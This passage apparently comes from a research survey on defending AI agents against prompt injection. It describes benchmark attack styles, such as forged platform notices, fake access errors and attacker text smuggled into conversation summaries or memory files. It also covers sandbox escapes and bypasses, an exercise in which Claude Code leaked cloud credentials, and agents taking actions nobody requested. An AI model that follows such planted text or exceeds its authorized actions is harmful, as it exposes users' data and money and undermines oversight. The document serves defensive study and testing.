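| Model | ReplanInject: requests per attacked run | Share showing the attacker's call | AgentDojo: requests per attacked run | Share showing the attacker's call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 8.8% | 0.55 | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.18 | 5.7% | 0.58 | 2.8% |
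| gpt-oss-120b | 1.25 | 6.7% | 0.52 | 2.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.08 | 6.8% | 0.47 | 0.5% |

The shares are low partly because Trident's planner proposed the attacker's call in fewer than 7% of attacked runs on ReplanInject and 1% on AgentDojo. But a low share also makes the user's job harder. More than nine in ten requests concerned the user's own task, even though all these runs contained an attack. In ordinary use, where attacks are presumably much rarer, a user might approve hundreds of legitimate requests before seeing a malicious one.

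On the same ReplanInject runs, Progent averaged between 1.17 and 3.29 approval requests per run, depending on the model. FIDES, with approvals turned on, averaged 1.19 with GPT-4.1 and 1.46 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, but an agent may propose many updates in one task. Trident's designers, using other models, counted more than one request per attacked run on that benchmark too.

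Trident depends on these approvals to complete tasks. Under attack in ReplanInject, it completed 54.2% to 74.2% of tasks with no limit on approvals, and 48.1% to 59.2% when *Trident* counted only runs that needed at most one. One group of attacks tried to exhaust the user's attention by splitting a malicious action into eight parts, each needing approval. Requests rose only from 0.91 to 0.92 per run, and no run produced more than six. The tests involved no real users, so they measure how often people would have to decide but not how well they would decide.

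### When software summarizes the conversation

A policy based on the user's request also depends on the software keeping track of what the user said. When a long conversation approaches the limit of what a model can read at once, the software has a model summarize the earlier turns and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In every case, the software inserted the model's summary as a message from the user.

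Progent writes its policy from the latest user message, normally once per session. Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request, because the agent completed the second task in a session in only 7 of 60 cases when the policy was fixed at the start, compared with 41 when it was rewritten. After a compaction, however, the latest user message could be a summary containing text from an attacker. In a test on banking tasks, the new policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases when the summary was in the user's position, and in none when the same summaries appeared as tool results.

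The attack can work even when the attacker's text contains no instruction. In another test, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice presented the attacker's account number as ordinary information. After compaction reduced the conversation to a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies written from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, or 59% when a newer model wrote the policy. Policies written from the user's own messages never allowed it.

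Newer models were good at noticing planted commands when they wrote the summaries. They flagged the attacker's account or address in 219 of the 220 summaries that had kept it from a planted instruction. An account number in a plausible notice gave them nothing to flag, and Fei and colleagues prove that no better summary could solve this problem. Let *p*_L be the probability that a system admits an account number from a legitimate record, and *p*_A the probability that it admits one from a forged record. Let *P*_L and *P*_A be the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. If the system sees only text, with no separate information about who wrote it, then

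*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A).

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The bound holds because the system's decision depends only on the text, so the probability of acceptance can differ by no more than the distance between the two distributions of text. If an attacker imitates a legitimate record perfectly, the distance is zero, and the system will accept the forgery exactly as often as the real record.

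Removing the attacker's account from the summary does not solve the problem either, because a policy that does not name the account can still allow payments to any recipient. Of 410 banking policies written from summaries without the attacker's account, 78 still allowed a payment to it. Moving the summary out of the user's position can cause the same problem, because this also removes the user's earlier messages. In the rent test, every policy written from the last request alone allowed payments to any recipient.

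Fei and colleagues therefore let the agent read the summary but send the policy model all the user's original messages, in order. The software attaches a cryptographic code to each message when it arrives, so nobody can later alter, repeat or reorder messages unnoticed. It also checks that none is missing, since losing a cancellation could restore a permission the user had withdrawn. If any check fails, the agent gets a policy that permits nothing, so an attacker can block the agent but cannot shape its policy.

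In 40 attacked sessions, 7 attacks succeeded when the policy came from the summary. None succeeded with the new method as long as the agent read the summary. When the software also gave the agent the summary as a tool result, the agent completed 19 of the 40 tasks. It completed 9 when both the policy and the agent used the summary as a user message, and 27 without compaction. The method still treats pasted text as the user's own. It also cannot verify a value that the user leaves a document to supply, unless the software can authenticate the document's source.

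OpenAI changed Codex in October 2026 so that the model that reviews its actions attributes summaries to the assistant, not the user. Fei and colleagues rewrote stored summaries to include a payment request falsely attributed to the user. The earlier version of Codex approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases, and the later version in none. Their own version of this filter worked as well as the cryptographic method while the records stayed inside one program, but failed when records passed through a file the agent could edit.

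### Memory from earlier sessions

Agents also carry information between sessions in memory files and saved conversations, and the same confusion about authorship can arise there. Fei and colleagues give the example of a project instruction file that the agent can edit and that the software loads as a user message in the next session. An attacker who gets the agent to write to this file can then appear to speak as the user. Reports from other agents can have the same effect. The problem also occurs without an attacker. In research that Fei and colleagues cite, systems that write memories recorded permissions the user had never given.

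Microsoft's safety guidance for its agent software advises developers to treat a session restored from an untrusted source as untrusted input. Someone who can alter the stored copy could change a message's recorded role, for example from tool to user, which would raise its level of trust.

At the start of each task, *Trident* marks as untrusted everything that earlier agent tasks wrote. This prevents an old attack from returning as a trusted fact, but notes that the agent made from the user's own words also become untrusted. SPA instead restores each value's original labels, so information from the user can remain trusted, provided that nobody can alter the stored labels.

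## Isolating the processes and tools that carry out actions

Once the checks allow a tool call, a program carries it out, and that program may be able to do far more than the call describes. Suppose a policy lets a coding agent run a project's tests. The tests are programs, and any contributor may have written them. If they run under the user's account, they can read the user's private files and send them anywhere. A sandbox limits what such a program can access, regardless of its code.

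### Processes, containers and virtual machines

A process is a running program. The operating system gives each process its own memory, which other processes normally cannot read, but a process can usually open any file its user can open. A container gives a group of processes a separate view of the machine, with its own files, process list and network connections. Containers on the same machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel or in the software that starts containers can let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, which gives a program fewer ways to escape, but it takes longer to start than a container.

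Escapes from containers do happen. Rashidi's (2026) review of 39 papers on this stage of an agent's work, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes "Leaky Vessels", a flaw in software that many agent sandboxes use to run containers. Before developers patched it, a specially made container could reach the host machine's files. One benchmark in the review adds known kinds of weakness to containers, and capable models can find and exploit them.

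Whichever boundary designers choose, they also have to limit access to files, the network and credentials. File limits determine which folders a program may read or change, and network limits determine which outside addresses it may contact. Credentials such as passwords and access keys can stay outside the sandbox, where a separate program adds them to outgoing requests, so the sandboxed program never holds them and cannot leak them. These limits reinforce one another. For example, a program that reads a private file but cannot contact any outside address has no direct way to leak it.

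### IsolateGPT and a separate process for each app

An agent that uses apps from several developers also needs boundaries between the apps. In *ISOLATEGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) describe a system, published at the NDSS security conference in 2025, that has a trusted hub and a separate "spoke" for each app. A spoke is a process containing the app, its own instance of a language model and its own memory. Suppose the user wants to email John the annual report from a cloud drive:

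1. The hub chooses the email app for the task and notes that it may need the drive app.
2. The hub starts the email app's spoke. With the user's permission, it passes on the request and any stored data the app needs.
3. The email spoke asks the hub for help with fetching a file. The hub sends back a fixed format for the request and another for the answer.
4. The email spoke fills in the request. If the user approves, the hub passes it to the drive spoke.
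5. The drive spoke returns the file through the hub, again with the user's approval.

Ordinary software in the hub and spokes handles these messages, so one app's model cannot contact another's directly. The software discards any message in the wrong format. It could check a date or a number automatically, but free text might contain an instruction, so the user has to screen it. If the hub's plan did not include the exchange, the user sees a warning in the permission request.

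In one test, a malicious taxi app told the model to add $10 to a competitor's fare. This worked when both apps shared a model. It failed in IsolateGPT, where each app had its own model and a spoke without any app compared the fares. (The later attack that left a competitor out altogether worked through the app descriptions, which the hub still reads.)

Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% led to a permission request, always with a warning, and the rest failed. Whether the attacks that led to a request would succeed depends on how users respond, which the test did not measure.

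IsolateGPT completed as many benchmark tasks as the version without isolation, but it took longer.

| Type of query | Number of queries | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps that work together | 21 | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

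The paper's main performance figure is an overhead below 30% for about three-quarters of the queries, but that includes the 42 that needed no app. The average time roughly doubled for queries that used several apps. IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run on a sample of the queries. Some of the delay came from starting every spoke from scratch in the test, which a system in regular use could avoid.

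IsolateGPT does not try to prevent attacks within a single app, so a malicious email can still take over the email app's model, which has access to whatever that app can read. The attack cannot reach the drive without going through the hub, and the user must approve any irreversible action, such as sending an email.

### SPA and a temporary container for each tool

*SPA* isolates individual tools and gives them no model of their own. After checking a plan's labels, it can run each tool in a short-lived container with no network access and read-only files. The tool runs as a user without special privileges, and SPA stops it if it exceeds a time limit. The tool and the agent exchange only JSON data, and SPA checks each value against the schema the tool declared.

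These limits suit a tool that extracts tables from a PDF, even if an attacker wrote the tool. But a tool that sends email needs a network. SPA's alternative is to run such a tool inside the agent's own process, so tools that can do some of the most serious harm run without the container's protection.

### Containment in Anthropic's products

Willison often complains that developers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, so it is hard to know how much to trust them. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published that May, as an exception. It describes a different form of isolation for each of three products.

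In claude.ai, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers in a container that uses gVisor, software that sits between a program and the real kernel. Files in the container last only for the session. The code cannot reach the user's computer, which protects the user's files but also prevents Claude from working on them directly.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's own machine. It originally asked for permission before changing files, running commands or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Anthropic then added a sandbox built on tools for restricting ordinary processes, Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. Inside it, commands can read files but write only in the project's workspace, and they have no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. A process outside the sandbox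 still decides whether each command has to run inside it, so a persuasive injection or a careless approval can let a command run outside the sandbox.

Cowork is meant for office workers, who may not be able to judge whether a command is safe. Anthropic therefore put it in a virtual machine that could access only a folder chosen by the user and a settings folder, and kept credentials outside. At first the whole agent ran in the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and kept code execution inside. According to Anthropic's support pages, Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default, each in its own temporary sandbox, although existing desktop installations can still run locally.

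The virtual machine also kept out companies' own security software. Administrators could retrieve event logs afterwards, but they could not monitor activity inside it as they could with other programs.

Anthropic also reports that in an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included instructions to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so the model had no sign of an attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access reliably stop this kind of theft.

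In another case, outside researchers found that a malicious file could make Cowork upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork's network filter allowed the connection because Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers to work. The filter checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. The filter now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing every operation the domain offers. COBRA has the same difficulty with websites that do not publish a list of their operations.

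The established components, such as gVisor and the virtual machine software, held up in all these cases, but Anthropic's own network filter failed. The company concludes that custom components are often the weakest part of a sandbox. Its account covers only failures it found or others reported to it, but it had little reason to exaggerate the faults in its own code.

### Sandboxes in other coding agents

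OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has defaults similar to Claude Code's. Its commands can read files almost anywhere, write only in the workspace and use the internet only if the user allows it. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why these limits were hard to enforce on Windows. One built-in option suited apps whose needs are known in advance, unlike those of a coding agent. Another was a disposable virtual machine, but Codex has to work with the user's actual files and tools.

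OpenAI's first Codex sandbox for Windows blocked the network by changing settings that most programs check before connecting, but a program could ignore the settings and connect anyway. In the current version, Codex runs commands under separate user accounts created for the sandbox, and the Windows firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. Setting this up requires administrator permission, which the first design had tried to avoid.

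OpenAI (2026) adds a list of approved network destinations for its own staff and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex keeps its login credentials in the operating system's secure storage. When an action would cross the sandbox boundary, a second model can approve it without asking the user. Some common commands, such as those that only view information on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without any approval.

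GitHub assumes that its agents will try to misuse whatever they can reach. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent runs in a container without any secrets. Three other containers hold the firewall, the gateway to the tools and the connection to the model, along with the keys these need. The agent cannot change a project directly and can only propose changes. After it exits, ordinary software removes secrets from the proposals and enforces limits, such as a maximum of three proposed code changes per run. GitHub's documentation lists the components that must be trusted, including the kernel, the software that runs the containers and the three supporting containers, and leaves side channels out of scope.

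Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared the source code of 13 open coding agents, including Google's Gemini CLI, and found no standard approach.

| Isolation | Agents |
|---|---|
| None; commands run directly on the user's machine | Gemini CLI, Aider, OpenCode |
| A fresh process for each command | mini-swe-agent |
| Saved copies of the project, for undoing changes | Cline |
| Edits held in memory and not written to disk | Moatless Tools |
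| Operating-system sandbox | Codex CLI |
| Docker container | SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover, Prometheus |
| Not applicable, because the model cannot run commands | Agentless |

These methods do not all protect against the same harm. Cline's saved copies can restore a deleted file, but they cannot retrieve data that a command has already sent to someone. The agents without a sandbox rely mainly on people and rules. Aider's user selects the files and reviews every change. In the version Rombaut examined, Gemini CLI uses configurable rules to allow a tool, block it or ask the user.

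A list of forbidden commands is a poor substitute for a sandbox, because there are usually other ways to get the same effect. Rashidi cites a study that searched automatically for ways around 1,709 such lists from public projects. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable.

### Why a sandbox around the agent does not separate its tools

Operating systems have long kept programs apart, even when one user runs them all. When a script chains several programs together, each has its own memory and receives another's results only through an explicit channel. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) looked for the same separation in agents. They compare the model to an untrusted user, the software around it to the kernel, tools to the services the kernel offers, and the model's context to memory.

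The four general-purpose assistants examined run on a user's machine and accept "skills", which are packages of instructions, and sometimes tools, from other developers. None of them isolated its tools from one another. Tools called in sequence shared the same model context, so text returned by the first could influence how the agent used the second.

One of the four, NemoClaw, runs another agent, OpenClaw, entirely inside a sandbox. The sandbox stopped attempts to overwrite the agent's core files, collect credentials, change its configuration and contact arbitrary websites. But a malicious skill could still read another skill's private log and write to the agent's memory, and one user could extract data from another user's session. The sandbox did not prevent these attacks because the attacker and the target were both inside it.

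If an agent in such a sandbox reads an outsider's email and then the payroll file, both texts end up in the same context, and an instruction in the email can lead the model to put salaries into its next message. This can happen without any program leaving the sandbox or opening a forbidden file. Separate containers for the mail and file tools would not prevent it if both tools returned their results to the same model.

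Pirch and colleagues used the recommended default settings wherever possible and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts. All 16 of their attacks worked on OpenClaw, 11 worked on NemoClaw, and 7 worked on IronClaw, which was designed with security as a main goal. Four of the 16 did not apply to IronClaw because it lacked the relevant features. The main tests used an open model, Qwen3.5, but most of the attacks on IronClaw also worked when it used GPT-5.5, so the weakness is largely in the software around the model.

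Their proposed remedy is to give each tool call a fresh context containing only the data it needs, with defined channels for its input and output. IsolateGPT similarly isolates each app, and the Dual LLM pattern isolates each piece of untrusted text. Anthropic warns that dividing the work can create a new weakness if the main agent trusts a subagent's report more than the original text. An attacker's instruction could then gain trust by passing through the subagent.

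### Gaps between checking an action and running it

The conditions that software checks may change before the action runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. For example, software might confirm that a file is safe, and another program might replace the file before the agent opens it. Agents are particularly exposed because the model may take time to decide what to do, or wait for the user, between reading something and acting on it.

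Rashidi describes a study of ten open-source browser agents in which a web page could change between the agent's plan and its click. Another study tested agents on 66 tasks designed to reveal this kind of flaw, where something changes between a check and the action that relies on it. Three countermeasures together reduced the share of runs with this flaw from 12% to 8%. One of them combines separate tools into one, which shortens the time between the check and the action.

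Some gaps last much longer because, as Rashidi writes, "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". A permission granted for one part of a task may remain valid after that part is finished. An agent may trust a plugin indefinitely after the user approves it once. A tool on someone else's server can change after the user has approved it, whereas a developer can keep a locally installed tool at a fixed version.

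Sometimes an agent acts before the check that is meant to authorize the action. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a malicious project run code in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings as it started, ran a command they contained, and only then asked whether the user trusted the folder. Rashidi found two flaws of this type listed in the US government's vulnerability database, one of which could have leaked the user's access keys. Anthropic fixed the problem by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running anything from the project's settings.

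The usual remedy is to check again immediately before acting, or to make the approval valid only for the exact state that the software checked. CXI's approvals, for example, lapse if the code repository changes. A single check can fail in a similar way if a file in a permitted folder is really a link to a file elsewhere. Anthropic therefore recommends finding out where a link leads before deciding whether the agent may open it.

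### Misuse of access the task needs

To send Bob his document, an agent needs access to the meeting notes, the document and the mail server. A sandbox can block access to everything else, but it has to allow these three. The email tool contacts the same server whether the notes contain Bob's address or an attacker's, so limits on file and network access do not protect the document.

An agent can also do damage with the access it has inside the boundary. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Cowork agent could harm anything in the folder the user had shared, and it lets users make a shared folder read-only or prevent deletions. GitHub points out that an agent without any secrets could still flood a project with pointless reports and code changes, so it both isolates the agent and limits the number and content of its submissions.

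Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, point out that sandboxing alone does not stop compositional attacks either, because each step is permitted. Their proposed operating system would replace general access to files and networks with narrow operations, such as sending a message, that the agent must declare before it starts. They also consider it necessary to label data and examine how permissions combine, because a narrow operation can still send the wrong data.

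Agents can misuse their permissions even without an attacker. Rashidi describes a study of about 7,500 runs that measured how often coding agents took actions nobody had requested. With Claude Code, the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed a sentence stating what the agent was authorized to do. The agent's permissions covered all of these actions, so a sandbox with the same permissions would have allowed them.

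Sandboxes and rules for individual calls therefore deal with different failures, but researchers have mostly tested them separately. Rashidi's review includes five papers on isolation and six on access control, and none compares the two approaches on a shared benchmark. It is unclear how many attacks each would stop that the other would miss.

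## What tests show about security, usefulness and cost

Designers usually test a defense on tasks and models they choose themselves, so their results are hard to compare. A few recent studies have run several designs on the same tasks. The ranking of the designs depends heavily on how much of a task an agent can plan before it reads anything.

AgentDojo's tasks favor designs that fix the plan in advance. Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data-dependent by the definition FIDES uses. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only tasks that force the agent to revise its plan, and finds six. A request to pay a bill stored in a file, for example, needs no revision, because it always takes one call to read the file and one to send the money. A design that fixes those two calls in advance can still complete the task, and it blocks every attack that needs a third call. AgentDojo's files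 and messages also contain few legitimate instructions, so a defense can ignore every instruction in outside text without failing many tasks.

### ReplanInject

ReplanInject, the benchmark built by Trident's designers, has 45 tasks that require the agent to read untrusted content. Of these, 21 concern banking, 14 office work, 6 Slack and 4 travel. It uses AgentDojo's tools, but its data belongs to a new fictional organization, so no model can have memorized it.

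In 22 of the tasks, the content determines a condition or a choice, such as whether a venue is confirmed. In another 18, it determines which actions the agent must take and how many, as with the caterer's email. Three requests specify only where to look, and two list every action and serve as controls.

Each task has two attacker goals, one that needs the same kind of tool as the user's task and one that needs a different kind. The attacker's text is always inside the content the agent must read, and it comes in four styles:

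- a continuation of the document in its author's voice
- a forged notice from the platform
- a forged access error whose supposed remedy is the attack
- a request to whatever maintains the agent's permissions to allow the attacker's call

One pass through the benchmark therefore takes 360 attacked runs and 45 without an attack.

### Five designs on the same tasks

Some of these systems ask the user to approve certain calls, so their attack success rate depends on the user's answers. *Trident* calculates the rate under two assumptions. The worst case is that the user approves every request. The other is that an attentive user rejects any request that shows the attacker's call, so an attack succeeds only if that call runs without the user seeing it first. Real users would fall somewhere between the two.

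| Design | Model | AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject attack success, every request approved | ReplanInject attack success, attentive user | Cost per AgentDojo run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | GPT-4.1 | 56.9% | 20.2% | 68.1% | never asks | $0.012 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 58.9% | 12.9% | never asks | $0.053 |
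| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | 46.4% | 9.8% | 0% | never asks | $0.034 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.8% | 8.8% | 0% | never asks | $0.076 |
| FIDES without approvals | GPT-4.1 | 26.8% | 5.1% | 0.1% | never asks | $0.025 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.1% | 3.3% | 0% | never asks | $0.100 |
| FIDES with approvals | GPT-4.1 | 46.0% | 36.6% | 6.5% | 0% | $0.026 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 75.2% | 6.0% | 0% | $0.117 |
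| Progent | GPT-4.1 | 64.0% | 35.4% | 33.1% | 11.9% | $0.028 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.1% | 55.7% | 7.0% | 5.8% | $0.100 |
| Trident | GPT-4.1 | 64.0% | 54.2% | 4.1% | 0% | $0.119 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.4% | 64.4% | 3.4% | 0% | $0.144 |

The attentive user stops every attack on Trident and on FIDES with approvals, but not every attack on Progent, whose users approve policy changes instead of individual calls. The paper also estimates that if Trident's user wrongly approved one in ten of the requests that show the attacker's call, at most 0.6% of attacks would have succeeded on ReplanInject.

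With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed more tasks than Trident. Its whole lead came from the 18 tasks in which the actions to take depend on the content, and in those it consulted the user about twice per run. It also lost much of its isolation, because its planner read free text derived from untrusted data in 90% of runs with that model. After such a read, only the user's review could stop an attacker from triggering a consequential call.

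Trident's planner received far less of the planted attack text, which was typically 428 characters long. The researchers searched each planning model's input for pieces of that text. The models in the undefended agent and Progent received a median of 376 to 400 characters of it. No Trident planner received a piece longer than 46 characters, and the longer fragments that reached it also appeared in runs without an attack or in the planner's own proposals.

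The information budgets did not affect these results, because the researchers set them too high to run out. When they replayed the GPT-4.1 runs with a cap of 32 bits on each budget, the share of tasks completed fell from 54.2% to 49.0% and attack success fell from 4.1% to 3.1%. The tests therefore support the policies, the approvals and hiding text from the planner, but provide little evidence of how useful the budgets are in practice.

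With GPT-4.1, Trident cost 3.8 times as much as Progent on ReplanInject. An average Trident run took 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all of that time was spent on calls to language models, while the monitor's checks and the tools together took under 6%.

It also failed most of the open-ended tasks it was designed for. On the 18 tasks where the content decides the actions, it completed between 22.0% and 41.4% of attacked runs, depending on the model. The researchers read the records of 48 failed runs and found that only one failed because the planner needed text that was hidden from it. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, so better models might avoid many of these failures.

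The ranking may favor Trident, because the same team designed Trident, built the benchmark, and wrote both its attacks and Trident's policies for it. Most of the tasks are also of the kind Trident is meant for. CaMeL and Progent ran with policies that their own developers had written for AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, which the team did not build, Trident completed no more tasks than Progent with either model in the table, but it was more secure. With GPT-4.1 and every request approved, 0.1% of attacks succeeded against Trident, compared with 4.6% against Progent.

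The team also chose older models because developers have trained the newest ones to resist the kinds of attack in these benchmarks. Using older models makes it easier to see what each defense contributes, but the attack rates do not predict what would happen to a current agent.

### Why CaMeL completes so few tasks

CaMeL's planner writes its program before anything has read the content, but in ReplanInject, what the program should do depends on that content. Of CaMeL's 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, 116 completed the task. In 574, the policy blocked a harmless call because it depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

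In this test, a refusal ended the run, although CaMeL's design allows the interpreter to ask the user for approval instead. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, approvals raised FIDES's share of completed tasks from 3.3% to 75.2%. Even if approvals had let all 574 refused runs succeed, CaMeL would have completed 57% of its runs.

CaMeL's results on AgentDojo are also far below the 77% its designers reported. Without attacks, it completed 42.3% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Trident* does not explain the gap. One likely cause is the model, since the 77% came from o3, a reasoning model that may write better programs. The policies are probably another, since CaMeL completed many fewer banking tasks with them turned on in Garby and colleagues' tests.

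A separate team, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), got similarly low figures in *AutoDojo*. They ran CaMeL on five models with its designers' own code and policies, and it completed between 26.3% and 52.6% of tasks when not under attack. They left out the office tasks, where a fixed plan works best, so their figures should be somewhat lower than those for the whole benchmark. Still, 77% looks like the score of a strong model under favorable conditions rather than what a developer should expect.

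### AgentDyn and instructions that help

Outside text often contains instructions that the agent should follow, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. Every task in the AgentDyn benchmark includes at least one such instruction. The benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub projects and daily life, and 560 test cases that include an attack. Its tasks take an average of 7.1 steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent has about 33 tools, compared with 20 in AgentDojo.

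Li and colleagues found none of the defenses they tested acceptable for real use. CaMeL and DRIFT both depend on an initial plan, and both lost most of their usefulness on tasks that required changing it. DRIFT drafts a sequence of tool calls in advance, checks each call against that sequence, and has a model remove suspected instructions from tool results. Progent failed because the model that writes its rules had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools. The AgentDyn team includes designers of DRIFT, so it had little reason to exaggerate that system's failures.

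CaMeL had the most extreme result. According to Ma and colleagues, it completed no tasks with any model and let no attacks through. They chose not to run it on AgentDyn themselves because that would first have required writing extensive policies for each group of tasks.

In reruns with GPT-4o-mini and no attacks, DRIFT completed 18.3% of AgentDyn's tasks and Progent 6.7%, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent. Progent does much better on ReplanInject, probably because that benchmark reuses tools for which Progent's designers had already written policies, and because every policy update was approved in the test.

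ROPE, a newer system from several members of the same team, blocks a call only when a sensitive argument comes from untrusted content instead of the user, so the plan can still change. It completed 43.3% of tasks. The loss was larger with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where completion fell from 36.7% to 25.0%. No outside group has yet reported a comparable result for ROPE.

### Attackers who adapt

All these benchmarks use fixed attacks, and tests of this kind made filters and training look much safer than they were. Nasr and colleagues included no architectural defenses in their adaptive tests, so the evidence for these defenses comes from smaller studies.

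Narisetty and colleagues ran an independent test of Progent. They work at LaunchSafe, which sells agent security tools based on the same general approach, so they had an interest in the approach succeeding, though not in Progent itself. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, served as the agent and also wrote Progent's policies. They took the first eight tasks in three of AgentDojo's workplaces, ran everything three times and averaged the results.

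| Workplace | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent under adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defense | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

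Progent reduced attack success about sixfold, but the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task and completed far fewer tasks. In the office tests, Progent halved the agent's usefulness even though no attacks had succeeded without it.

This is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. The adaptive attack, which presented malicious actions as already authorized, was a single handwritten template that nobody revised after seeing the results, and its wording may have been less effective on the agent. The model was also poor at carrying out attacks, and in the office setting it could achieve only three of the six attacker goals even when asked directly. Repeating the runs shows that the averages are stable, but not that a better attack would fail. Narisetty and colleagues name two attacks they did not try: one optimized by a computer with access to the model's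 weights, and one that uses only tools the policy already permits.

Ma and colleagues tested more defenses, ten in total, against a stronger attacker on the bank, Slack and travel tasks from AgentDojo. The attacker is a language model that writes a text, receives only the number of times the text succeeded across several user requests, and revises it over six rounds. It isn't told which defense is in use. Some of the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent are given below.

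| Defense | Tasks completed without attacks | Success of AgentDojo's fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |

The filter stopped the fixed attack every time but failed to stop more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks. Attack success rates changed much less for the systems that restrict actions. Of these, DRIFT weakened most, probably because it relies on a model to recognize planted instructions. Attack success against it more than doubled on every model. Attacks on CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8% of the time on each of the five models, and the adaptive attack did no better than the fixed one.

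The results are encouraging but partly a matter of definition, because a search like this mainly finds better wording, and wording should make no difference to software that checks where an argument came from. The search also had a small budget, and for Progent and DRIFT it used a different supporting model from the one in the final test. Ma and colleagues therefore treat those attack success rates as lower bounds. They found one clear weak spot in Progent, in cases where the user's request left the choice of action to outside content. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, attacks succeeded in 5 of these 24 cases, compared with 13 of the other 365.

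Trident's designers tried attacks aimed at their own system's weak points. With GPT-4.1 as the model and every approval request granted, an automated search for attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time, about as often as the best fixed style of attack. An attack that presented the attacker's value as a correction to the user's request succeeded 10.0% of the time against Trident and 42.6% of the time against Progent. Every successful attack on Trident first appeared in an approval request, so an attentive user could have stopped it. But a plausible correction to an expected payment is the kind of request a busy user is most likely to approve.

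The search against PACE failed on all 30 of its targets, but this is weaker evidence of security than it seems. Li and colleagues, who designed PACE, chose only targets outside what the user had authorized, which PACE is built to refuse, so the search did not cover harm within the user's authorization.

The same difference between models and ordinary software appears in a simpler setting, where the attacker tries to extract secrets from a model's instructions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks by a system that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This result doesn't apply directly to agents with tools, because checking a response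 for known secrets is much easier than deciding whether an email should go to a particular address.

### Attacks that keep to the task

In Bob's case, an attacker can replace the address without an extra tool call or an instruction. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such attacks at Amazon, which they call task tampering. In one example, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which lists $899.99. The buyer's evidence gives a false reason for paying $1,074.99. The attack changes only the amount of a refund that the agent has to issue anyway.

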